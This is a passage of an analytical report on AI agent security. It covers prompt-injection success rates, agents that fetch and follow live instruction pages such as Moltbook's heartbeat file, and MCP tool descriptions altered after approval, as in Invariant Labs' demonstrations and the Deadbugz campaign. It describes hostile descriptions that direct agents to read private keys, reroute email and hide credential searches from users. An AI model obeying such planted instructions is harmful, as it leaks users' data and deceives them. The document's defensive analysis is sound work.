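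OpenAI reports the clearest improvement. In its own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and direct attacks about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an indirect success rate of 0.21% for the newer model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 indirect attempts for an even chance of success against Sol and about 330 against Astra.

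Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The attacks were a fixed set from before Astra's release, and an attacker who adapted them to Astra might succeed more often.

Real injections from the web are much weaker than contest attacks. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, in four different formats. The closed commercial models complied with the injections in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Small open-source models complied in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Across all models, compliance was highest for plain text, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% for the page's underlying code. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows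 a passage was hidden. Claude Code makes the same conversion before a small model reads the page, though the 8% does not carry over to that model because the study's small models were not Anthropic's.

Some of the low compliance rates in that study are misleading. When the models received a page's complete raw response, they complied only 0.2% of the time, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error because the input was too long. In six other cases, a model correctly identified the injection but still followed it.

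| Test | Setting | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models from 2025 | Tools, coding and computer use | About 272,000 attempts by people who adapted | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt, depending on the model |
| VentureBeat on Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Digital Applied on Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
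| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own agent tests | Automated attacks | 0.21% on average |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's coding, tool and computer-use scenarios | 1,810 fixed attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% for at least one success |
| Khodayari and colleagues, closed models | Summarising web pages | 100 real injections, not adapted | 0.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they count. The outside evidence is also not completely independent of the companies, because researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the contest paper and AI companies helped sponsor the contest.

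### Can training solve the problem?

Hardly anyone expects the success rate of these attacks to reach zero. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. People disagree about how far to trust a low rate. Some expect training and filtering to make failures rare enough for agents to read strangers' text and still have the power to take consequential actions. Others, including David C at the NCSC, want designers to assume that some attacks will work and to limit the damage in advance.

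OpenAI's results are the best evidence that training helps. The company trains its models to resist injections generated by an automated attacker, GPT-Red, while still completing the user's task. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's own tests and by more than two thirds on Gray Swan's attacks. In another test, OpenAI put a message board with improper instructions in an agent's path. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. Failure rates in the contest also differed seventeenfold between the best and worst models, which would be hard to explain if the basic design of language models fixed the failure rate.

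Another argument on this side is practical: companies let employees read their email even though employees, like agents, fall for fraudulent messages. An organisation can accept some failures if they are rare and it can correct them.

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does, because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers use training and labels to try to add one. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. The results for Opus 4.6 support part of this argument, since more than half the attacks on the graphical interface eventually got past the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues also cite work in which attackers adapted their methods and broke defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

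The missing boundary rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't determine how often a well-trained model will fail. A failure rate of one in a million would be consistent with David C's account of how models work. The measured rates show how often models failed, but only against attacks that testers thought of, on models that existed at the time, and attackers are free to look for other attacks.

The risk depends on whether the remaining failures are scattered accidents or weaknesses that an attacker can find and reuse. If they are scattered, an attacker's results would be unreliable, and a low average failure rate would mean a low risk. A reusable weakness is worse because one piece of text could work on many agents. The contest results suggest that reusable weaknesses exist. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families, and successes kept accumulating at a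 steady pace. However, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in coding failed, which is evidence against reusable weaknesses.

In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six hidden instructions, then asked his home agent system about the bins in three ways. Four of the instructions reached the models, which reported them and obeyed none. Saxton still relies on limits enforced outside the model, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". Three runs on one page cannot establish a failure rate, but his reasoning for using outside limits does not depend on one.

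The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle. David C recommends making injection harder as well as limiting what the system can do. OpenAI monitors its agents' behaviour and tells them to ask for approval before certain purchases and messages. For now, the evidence favours containment wherever a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. A failure rate of one in 500 may be acceptable for a summary that a person will check, but not for an agent that can move money, or one that saves what it reads to memory and carries injected text into later sessions.

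Better tests could change that judgement. Independent testers would need to give skilled attackers many attempts against a new model and publish how the success rate grows with more attempts. If the rate levelled off near zero in both browsing and coding, and stayed there in later releases, that would be strong evidence for training. If it kept climbing, David C's position would be hard to dispute. Companies that run agents could settle more of the question by publishing how many confirmed hijackings they see and how many tasks their agents complete.

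## Instructions the agent is told to fetch and follow

Some agents take instructions from a web page because their owner told them to. The owner may ask an agent to join a service by following the page at a link, or install a skill that sends the agent to the skill publisher's latest guide. If the agent keeps returning to that page, whoever controls the page can give the agent new instructions by editing it.

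Telling an agent to fetch and follow a page differs from indirect prompt injection because the owner has granted authority in advance to text that may not exist yet, so a model that follows the page is doing what the owner told it to do. A well-trained model may still refuse a plainly harmful request, but it has little reason to question one that only differs from last week's. Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not help, because the owner has designated the page as instructions.

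### Moltbook's instruction file

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in late January 2026. Its agents typically ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that stays active on its owner's computer and connects to messaging apps. OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist.

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how an agent joined Moltbook. Its owner sent it a link to a skill file on the site, which told the agent to save copies of the site's instructions and add an item to its own checklist. Once at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch the heartbeat file from moltbook.com again and follow it, so the saved copy gave no protection against later edits.

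Willison warned on January 30 that the site's owner could turn on its users or be hacked. A single edit to the file could have given new instructions to every agent that fetched it on schedule, and people were connecting these agents to their private email. The homepage listed 32,912 agents that day, but nobody has established how many were fetching the file.

The next day, the security company Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer that the site's database was open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's public code contained a database key. Such a key is safe to publish if access rules limit what it can open, but Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone could read about 1.5 million agents' access tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some containing keys to other services. An intruder could use a token to post as that agent, and could also edit any post on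 the site. The maintainer closed the gaps in stages, finishing a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

404 Media reported that the exposure let anyone take control of the agents "to post whatever they want". This was control of their Moltbook accounts, not of the programs on people's computers. To reach those programs, an intruder could have planted instructions in posts and hoped the models followed them, as in an ordinary prompt injection. Changing the heartbeat file would have been more powerful, but Wiz does not mention the file. Sites often store such files outside the database, so access to the database would not necessarily have let an intruder change the file.

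There seems to be no public evidence that anyone misused Moltbook's heartbeat file. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Form Without Function*, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files from January 30 to March 5 and listed six changes, including posting limits and a rule against cryptocurrency promotion. None looks hostile. But only 12 of the copies are of the heartbeat file, or about one every three days. After February 5, when Moltbook shortened the heartbeat interval to 30 minutes, an agent could have read the file more than 100 times between copies, so a hostile version that lasted an hour could easily be missing from the archive. The misuse that researchers documented came through posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people bypassing the site's checks on agents to run spam and injection campaigns.

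The harmless edits suggest how much control the file provided over agents. Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote it to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed. Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to the new instruction, but they had only four days of data after the change, and the number of active agents had been falling since mid-February.

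Their other results are also less clear than they first appear. After the rule against cryptocurrency promotion, the number of such posts in the main community fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because most of the decline came from less posting overall. The researchers also argue that agents ignored general advice until it became a step in the checklist. But when upvoting became a step, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Moltbook could influence its agents through the file, but these figures do not show that it could direct them precisely.

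### Skills and documentation services

Moltbook's schedule was unusual, but many skills send agents to outside pages for further instructions. In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how such a skill can change after people approve it. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR published a skill for building web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill told the agent to follow setup documentation at an address AIR controlled.

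At first the web address led to Google's real documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The method is better established than the number of agents reached, since the scanners examined only the files in the skill.

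Criminals have also used outside pages to deliver instructions. Unit 42 found two malicious skills that would not work until the agent or user completed a supposed prerequisite by following instructions on a text-sharing site.

A publisher can also lose control of an address, for example when the owner renames a GitHub account and someone else registers the old name. Skills.sh, a large public catalogue, downloads skills directly from GitHub and keeps no copies. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills in two catalogues that pointed to seven repositories an outsider could have taken over. The researchers reserved the names linked to the more popular repositories to keep attackers from using them.

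Documentation services can bring in instructions from people the developer never chose to trust. Context7, run by Upstash, supplies coding agents with current documentation for software libraries. It let each library's maintainers add "Custom Rules" for AI readers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Noma Labs found Context7 delivered these rules exactly as written. A developer who trusted Context7 therefore also let the maintainers of every library the agent looked up send instructions to the agent.

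The US vulnerability database entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected and warns that attackers could have used the rules to steal credentials. PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reports no confirmed exploitation when the flaw became public. Upstash added filtering, but filtering the rules is difficult because they are supposed to contain instructions, so the filter cannot simply remove them all.

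### How many skills do this

Estimates range from 3% to more than half of published skills, mainly because the studies count different things. Snyk (2026), which sells security scanners, examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, and from skills.sh. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) cites a larger scan by AIR. PromptArmor's *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* covers six marketplaces and GitHub.

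| Study | Sample | Method | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | ClawHub skills, February 2026 | Automated scan, with people reviewing hundreds of skills | Fetching outside content at runtime and acting on it | 2.9% |
| Snyk | The same skills | The same | Reading any untrusted third-party content | 17.7% |
| AIR, cited by Li and colleagues | 142,836 published skills | Scan of published skills | Referring to an outside source of instructions that could change | 12.5% |
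| PromptArmor | 1,046,413 skills after removing duplicates | Analysis of the skills' links and packages | Using any outside package or web address | 52.1% |

AIR's definition is the closest to the arrangement discussed here, and the skills it flagged had a combined 6.7 million installations. Its figure may be too high, since a skill can refer to a page that the agent seldom opens. Snyk's 2.9% is narrower because it covers only skills that fetch content and act on it. PromptArmor's figure is a poor measure of how many skills fetch instructions, because it includes ordinary references and placeholder addresses. Together, the figures suggest that between a few percent and an eighth of skills let an outside page influence what the agent does.

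All three companies sell products that address the problem. The market has also changed since Snyk's scan. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (November 2026) counted 48,682 skills on ClawHub alone.

Snyk found that 21% of the malicious skills it had confirmed fetch outside content, compared with 2% of the 100 popular skills it checked on skills.sh. In a separate set of 157 malicious skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found that downloading and running outside code was the most common technique. Because some popular skills fetch content, a ban on fetching would also block some legitimate publishers.

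### Who controls the agent?

Critics argue that these arrangements transfer control of the agent to the publisher. The owner grants permissions, such as reading email or running commands, but the publisher decides how the agent uses them. The publisher doesn't need the owner's password, because the agent is already signed in. Li and colleagues call a skill that fetches its instructions "a pointer rather than a specification", and argue that reviewing the skill reveals nothing about the instructions it will fetch later. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), makes a similar argument about Moltbook's heartbeat, which it classifies as "remote prompt execution" through an automatic update.

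The publisher of the fetched page gains partial control over the agent. They cannot exceed limits that the owner enforces outside the model, and the model may refuse or misunderstand the page's instructions. The owner can also delete the instruction to fetch the page, although text the agent has already saved may remain.

Automatic software updates transfer control too. Browsers, phones and Claude Code install new code that few users read. An update can do anything the program has permission to do, and there is no model that could refuse to carry it out. Live instructions also have benefits similar to those of updates. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that many changes to skills on GitHub refine or complete them. When Moltbook rewrote its heartbeat file in March, the revised file directed agents to a new starting point on the site, which agents using the old checklist would have missed.

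The comparison is weaker on signing. Software makers commonly sign updates with a private key, and the installed program rejects an update without a valid signature, so someone who breaks into the download server but lacks the key cannot send out a working update. Moltbook's agents used an encrypted connection, which confirmed that the text came from moltbook.com but not who had written it. A signature could have helped against a break-in, though not against the site's owner. Signing can fail for software too. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders placed a backdoor in updates that the company then signed. Li and colleagues point out that a signature on a skill's own files does not cover the documents the skill fetches.

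Version numbers let an administrator delay an update, compare it with the previous version or undo it. Moltbook numbered its skill file, but agents fetched whatever heartbeat file was at the address, and owners had no setting to keep an earlier version. Zerhoudi and colleagues had to reconstruct the history from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. AIR's skill, like an OpenCode configuration file that links to live instructions, could have kept the same version number and fingerprint while the linked instructions changed.

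Software updates are easier to review than agent instructions in most ways, but not all. A software maker can test an update on its own program and release it to a few users first, while a skill's publisher may not know which models will read the instructions. Programmers can also analyse what code is able to do, but Li and colleagues say no tool can reliably predict what a page of prose will lead a model to do. In February, Snyk found that publishing on ClawHub required only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old, with no security review. An owner could read Moltbook's heartbeat file far more easily than a compiled program, but this helps little when the agent acts on each new version before the owner has seen it.

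The reply is strongest in principle on the range of possible effects, since code can do more than instructions to an agent. But an updater usually gives power to a company that already had it, because the company wrote the program. A fetched instruction file can give power to someone whose service needs very little. Moltbook needed agents to read posts and write replies, but its file could instruct an assistant that also had access to its owner's email and files. The same instruction could also have different effects on different computers, depending on what each agent could access.

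The reply therefore works for an agent's maker that sends its own instructions through a signed, versioned updater, since the owner already trusts that company with the whole program. It does not work for a website or skill publisher that asks for the same trust without those controls. Owners did not need to give Moltbook that trust to take part. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran OpenClaw agents on the site for a week using a seven-step checklist they had written themselves. Those agents could still encounter hostile posts, but Moltbook could not change their routine by editing its heartbeat file.

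## Tools whose descriptions change after approval

Moltbook's users told their agents to follow instructions on a page that would keep changing. People who connect an agent to an outside tool usually mean to give the tool's operator much less control over the agent. They approve the tool because its name and description look harmless, and may not realise that the operator can send the agent a different description the next day.

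### How an agent learns what a tool does

In MCP, the program that runs the agent, such as Claude Code or the code editor Cursor, is called the client. The client requests a list of tools from a server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The client puts this text into the model's context. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool.

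A person may approve a server when adding it, approve a tool on first use, or confirm every call. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the form of approval to the client's developers.

The server may later change its list of tools. It should notify clients that have asked for such notices, but the notice doesn't include the changes, so the client has to request the list again. If the server runs on the user's machine, its descriptions normally change only when someone updates the software, but the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time.

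A tool's description can steer an agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The model has to read the description to decide whether the tool is useful, and the text may include instructions about something else. The security company Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping". In the company's *Jumping the line*, a hostile description contained false advice about writing commands, and the clients tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed it when using other tools. Asking for approval before each call can't stop the description from influencing the model, which has already read it, but a person who notices what is wrong with the harmful call can still reject it.

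Claude Code loads full tool definitions only when needed, which keeps many descriptions out of the context, but the model still reads a tool's description before calling it.

### Approving a name or approving a text

When a person approves a tool based on its description, the client often records the approval under the name of the tool or server. If the server later changes the description but keeps the name, the approval still applies, even though nobody has approved the new text. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, reports that clients typically don't recheck the full definition after approval. Security writers call a malicious change like this a "rug pull".

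The tools page of the current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, allows the list of tools to change over time and doesn't require renewed approval. It tells clients to distrust "annotations", optional labels describing a tool's behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. It has no matching rule for descriptions, which it calls "human-readable" although the model reads them too.

The revision did make changes easier for clients to track. It requires servers to state how long a client may treat a tool list as fresh (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also forbids servers from showing different lists to different connections or changing a list as a side effect of other requests, although the list may depend on the caller's permissions. These rules help with honest servers, but a hostile server can ignore them. They also don't cover every honest server, because the specification sets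 no date for retiring older versions of the protocol (*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, 2026).

That leaves the decision to each client. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems published in March, states that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* credits Elastic Security Labs with a slightly weaker finding from 2025, that most clients don't ask for approval again.

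ChatGPT is an exception, at least for published apps. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, on OpenAI's forum, the developer jbrodriguez changed one tool description after approval and found that neither reconnecting nor reinstalling brought in the new text. The reply explained that ChatGPT stores the reviewed descriptions as a snapshot. ChatGPT handles servers that organisations add themselves in a similar way. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how administrators can refresh the tool list, and according to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*, they must then republish the app. ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators of waiting updates, so users may get errors from an outdated definition in the meantime.

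The snapshot fixes a tool's description, but calls still go to the developer's live server, which can change how it handles them, according to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. ChatGPT is less strict in developer mode, where users can refresh an app to pull in new descriptions, according to OpenAI's *Developer mode*.

Other programs prioritize keeping the tool list current. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, explains that the code editor Zed automatically reloads a server's tools when the server announces a change. Cursor users have asked for the same thing in *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum. They complain that the editor ignores such notices during a session, so tools that should appear after a login never do. Some servers don't send notices. BigCommerce's *Tool resynchronization*,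 written for developers who connect agents to the company's online shops, suggests fetching the list at the start of every conversation turn.

Each of these choices makes sense if the server is trustworthy, because an agent with an old list will call tools that no longer exist. But a client that reloads the list promptly also passes any hostile text to the model just as quickly, unless it first asks someone to approve the change. Cursor's reported failure to reload may have accidentally given its users some protection within a session.

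### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

The security company Invariant Labs publicised the problem on April 1, 2025, a few months after Anthropic introduced MCP. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor.

In one experiment, researchers connected Cursor to a server whose only visible purpose was to add two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool. Cursor's agent sent the server the user's keys for logging in to other computers and a settings file, which can contain passwords for other services. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog showed a simplified version of the call, and even the expanded view hid the stolen keys.

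The other experiment used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a hostile one that again offered an addition tool. The hostile tool's description gave the model false instructions about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The hostile tool never had to run, so the user would have seen only the trusted email tool running.

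In both experiments, the hostile text was in the description from the start. Invariant argued that a server could just as easily add it after approval, and soon demonstrated this. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a Pillar Security report, describes a second demonstration from April 2025, in which a harmless tool later changed its description and caused a trusted WhatsApp connection to send the user's chat history to an attacker.

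Invariant gives no success rates, and it sells tools to prevent such attacks. Its experiments used an early 2025 version of Cursor, and newer models resist injections better in most tests. The experiments show that the attack could work, but they are poor evidence of how often it would work today. Microsoft's incident response team still warned about such attacks on June 30, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*. In Microsoft's scenario, an approved agent treats an altered description as legitimate and leaks data through a call that looks normal.

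### The Deadbugz campaign

On August 10, 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests, or proposed changes, to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server to a project's configuration. Four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and the other two were submissions to directories. Two days later, Pillar Security published a report on the campaign, which it named Deadbugz.

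The server offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it, and both worked. It also counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, answered requests for its tool list with altered descriptions. These instructed the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. The server altered its prompts (ready-made instructions an MCP server can supply) in the same way. Pillar triggered the switch with harmless text and found the same logic in the server's public source code. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen only the harmless version.

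In the usual account of a rug pull, the operator edits a tool's description after gaining people's trust. The Deadbugz server instead contained the hostile text from the start and withheld it at first. Either way, the person would have approved one description and the model would later have read another.

A model would see the altered descriptions instead of the harmless ones only if its client requested the tool list again after the third call. The server's code advertised support for change notices, which would prompt some clients to reload the list. The July revision of MCP forbids servers from changing the list as a side effect of other requests, so a client that detects such a change has good reason to distrust the server, but it would have to compare the lists to detect one.

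When Pillar reviewed the 23 pull requests, 19 were closed, four were still open, and no project had merged any of them through GitHub. Pillar's check would miss any change that a maintainer had copied into a project by hand. Fogel reports no victims and no case of a real user's agent following the hostile instructions. Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that someone built a working switch and tried to distribute it. The maintainers' refusal to merge it is encouraging, although 23 near-identical requests from one account in just over an hour were unusually easy to spot.

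### Changed code and changed configuration

Reports of rug pulls often mention two earlier cases in which something other than the description changed. One is postmark-mcp, a counterfeit package for sending email through the Postmark service. According to Fogel, it gained users in 2025 before an update added code that secretly copied their outgoing email. This was an ordinary compromised package, and the attack didn't depend on persuading a model. An agent could read an accurate description, use the tool correctly and still leak every message.

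The other case is CVE-2025-54136, a flaw in Cursor that Check Point Research disclosed in August 2025. Cursor can read its list of MCP servers from a configuration file that a team shares in its code repository. Each entry may contain a command that starts a server on the user's machine. Once a user had approved an entry, Cursor didn't require new approval if the command changed. A colleague, or an intruder with permission to edit the repository, could replace a harmless command with a malicious one. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3 by requiring approval whenever an entry changes.

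The Cursor flaw is closer to a description change because the approval again remained in effect after the approved content changed. But the fix doesn't cover descriptions. A remote server's entry contains little more than its address, and the server can change its descriptions while the address stays the same.

| Case | What a person approved | What changed | Does the tool's description have to change? |
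|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration | An innocuous tool | The description | Yes |
| Deadbugz, if someone had accepted it | A server with two text tools | The descriptions and prompts, after three calls | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | A software package | The code, through an update | No |
| CVE-2025-54136 | An entry in a configuration file | The command in that entry | No |

### How often descriptions change in ordinary use

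A client could warn the user whenever a tool's description changes. Whether users would act on these warnings depends on how often honest developers change their tools' descriptions, which several 2026 studies have tried to measure.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring changes in what the model reads. It traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions published on npm, a large public package registry. Developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the servers' first versions by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. Rewritten descriptions and new tools were the most common changes. The 32.5% also includes tools whose inputs changed, and the study doesn't give a monthly rate.

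The official MCP registry has much more data, but it is less useful because it records a short description of each server, not the descriptions of individual tools. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Just over half had changed their registry description, software packages or network address, and 36.4% had changed the description. Another 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client could distinguish them from a takeover.

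In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found much less change. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days, and about three quarters of entries never changed. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of servers, because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out every server with only one version. The 4,547 servers that make up that 51.1% are 21% of the whole registry, close to the quarter of entries that Bharti saw change.

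| Study | What it compared | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in 515 servers on npm | First version to latest | 32.5% modified, 22.1% withdrawn |
| Kraishan | Registry entries of 8,900 servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% in any compared field, 36.4% in the description |
| Bharti | Registry entries | 30 days | 11.9% in any field, 3.3% in the description |

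Bharti also shows that a daily rate can suggest more servers change over a month than actually do. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. After 30 days, 11.9% had changed, compared with the 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, expected if each day's changes fell on servers at random. The measured share was lower because the same servers kept changing. The busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes, and new servers changed most. If tool descriptions follow the same pattern, someone with a handful of established servers might get few warnings from most of them and many from one or two.

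A server can rewrite all its tool descriptions without changing its registry entry, and Bharti warns against treating a stable entry as a sign of stable tools. None of the three studies measured how often live descriptions change on servers that people have already approved, which client developers would need to know.

Nearly all the changes are probably harmless. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, so the rate of obvious cases is likely below about one in 3,700. The search used fixed patterns, so it would miss disguised instructions, and a remote server may run code that differs from what its developer has published. Even so, if users were warned about every change, almost all the warnings would be false alarms.

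trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, an unsigned blog post by a security practitioner, describes the likely result. Most of the alerts come from routine updates and from developers working on their own servers, and teams often switch the alerts off in the second month. The post gives no figures, so this is only one practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with the studies.

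Reading the new text may not show whether a change is safe either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the revised description of a tool that finds train tickets includes advice that another tool can look up station codes. The advice is helpful, but it is also an instruction in one tool's description to use a different tool, and Invariant's email attack relied on the same kind of instruction. Comparing the old and new text shows a reviewer what changed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the advice is sensible.

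### Honest changes that cause trouble

Even well-intentioned changes to tools can make an agent perform worse. Liu and colleagues used a language model to revise 123 servers in ways that real developers do, and tested 12 models on the same 201 tasks before and after the changes. GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference. The researchers simulated the changes because many old versions of real servers no longer ran, so the drop from real updates may differ somewhat in size.

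A new release can also change what an identical call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If an agent used version 1.3 to create a code repository without specifying who could see it, the repository was public. Version 1.4 makes it private. The new default is safer, but an agent asked to publish a project could now leave it hidden and report success. In this case the tool's definition changed along with its behaviour, so a client that checked definitions for changes could have detected it.

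A tool's responses can change even when its server's version doesn't. For *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, keeping every server at a fixed version. Seven tools began to give different responses. Three of them changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, which suggests that something not covered by the version number had changed, perhaps another package the server relied on. The sample is small, and a different response isn't necessarily a worse one. But a client that compared only names, descriptions and version numbers could have missed all seven changes.

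## Why a passed test or check stops holding

For some tools in the *ProbeID* study, a test from the first week was out of date by the eleventh. The same can happen with anything an agent reads from outside. Even a thorough test before release can go out of date when the content changes, and so can the agent's own check of a page during a task.

### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. What an agent does on a task depends on its code, its model and the content it reads.
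2. A test uses the content as it stands at one moment.
3. Other people can change that content later, without a new release of the agent.
4. A pass is therefore evidence about the content in the test and about whatever resembles it closely enough.

Suppose two colleagues install the same version of a coding agent, with the same model and settings, and ask it to set up the same software library, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. On Monday evening, after the first agent has run the commands in the library's installation guide, the maintainers rewrite the guide, so the second agent runs different commands. The two programs' files are identical, and the developer's test report from the week before doesn't cover the new guide or its commands. If Tuesday's setup fails, the first colleague may be unable to reproduce the problem because their agent still has the old page in its cache.

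A failed test can go stale in the same way, as it did when Anthropic corrected its changelog and Claude Code started working again.

Every program meets inputs its developers never tried, but developers usually know that user input will vary, and they test a range of it. It is easier to think of a model catalogue or a changelog as part of the product, and to test with only the version that exists that day.

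The fourth step depends on what counts as a close resemblance. Programmers can often work this out from the code if a parser reads the content. For example, a new heading resembles the old ones if it has the same format. But nobody can list in advance which differences matter when a model reads the content.

Some tests avoid the problem because their results don't depend on the external content. If an agent has no means of making payments, no web page can make it pay, and a test confirming this stays valid until someone gives the agent a new tool or permission. The problem applies to tests of what an agent chooses to do with the tools and permissions it has.

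### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a developer has an agent read outside content 300 times and it never fails. If every read has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of getting through all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so a rate of 1% or more would seldom produce such a clean result. Setting the chance at exactly 5%, the usual convention, gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the test at 95% confidence:

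*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%

A quick approximation is three divided by the number of trials.

Agents read a lot, so even a 1% failure rate matters. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 reads is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the worst case consistent with the test, and the true rate could be zero. But 300 clean trials are not enough for the developer to promise that the next 100 reads will probably all go well.

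| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Chance of at least one failure in 100 reads at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

Even the last row is reassuring only if the agent reads just 100 pages. A product with many users could easily make 10,000 reads a day, and a failure rate of 0.05% would then produce an average of five failures daily.

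These figures also assume that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. A developer might reach 300 trials by running the agent 30 times on each of ten pages. The repeated runs show how much the model's behaviour varies on the same text. But if failures depend mainly on the page, the developer has in effect tested only ten cases, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 26% for the share of pages that cause failures.

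The bound also stops applying if later content differs from the sample. Suppose the agent never fails on ordinary documentation but fails half the time on pages with a layout introduced after the test. If those pages later make up 2% of what it reads, its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Even a million trials on the old pages would not have revealed this. The failure rate can also go from zero to 100% at once, as it did for Claude Code's startup when one heading changed.

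An adversary makes the sample even less relevant. The calculation depends on future pages being random draws from the same collection as the tested ones, but an attacker searches for text that makes the agent fail. The average failure rate over ordinary pages then matters much less than whether the attacker can find a harmful page and get the agent to read it.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025

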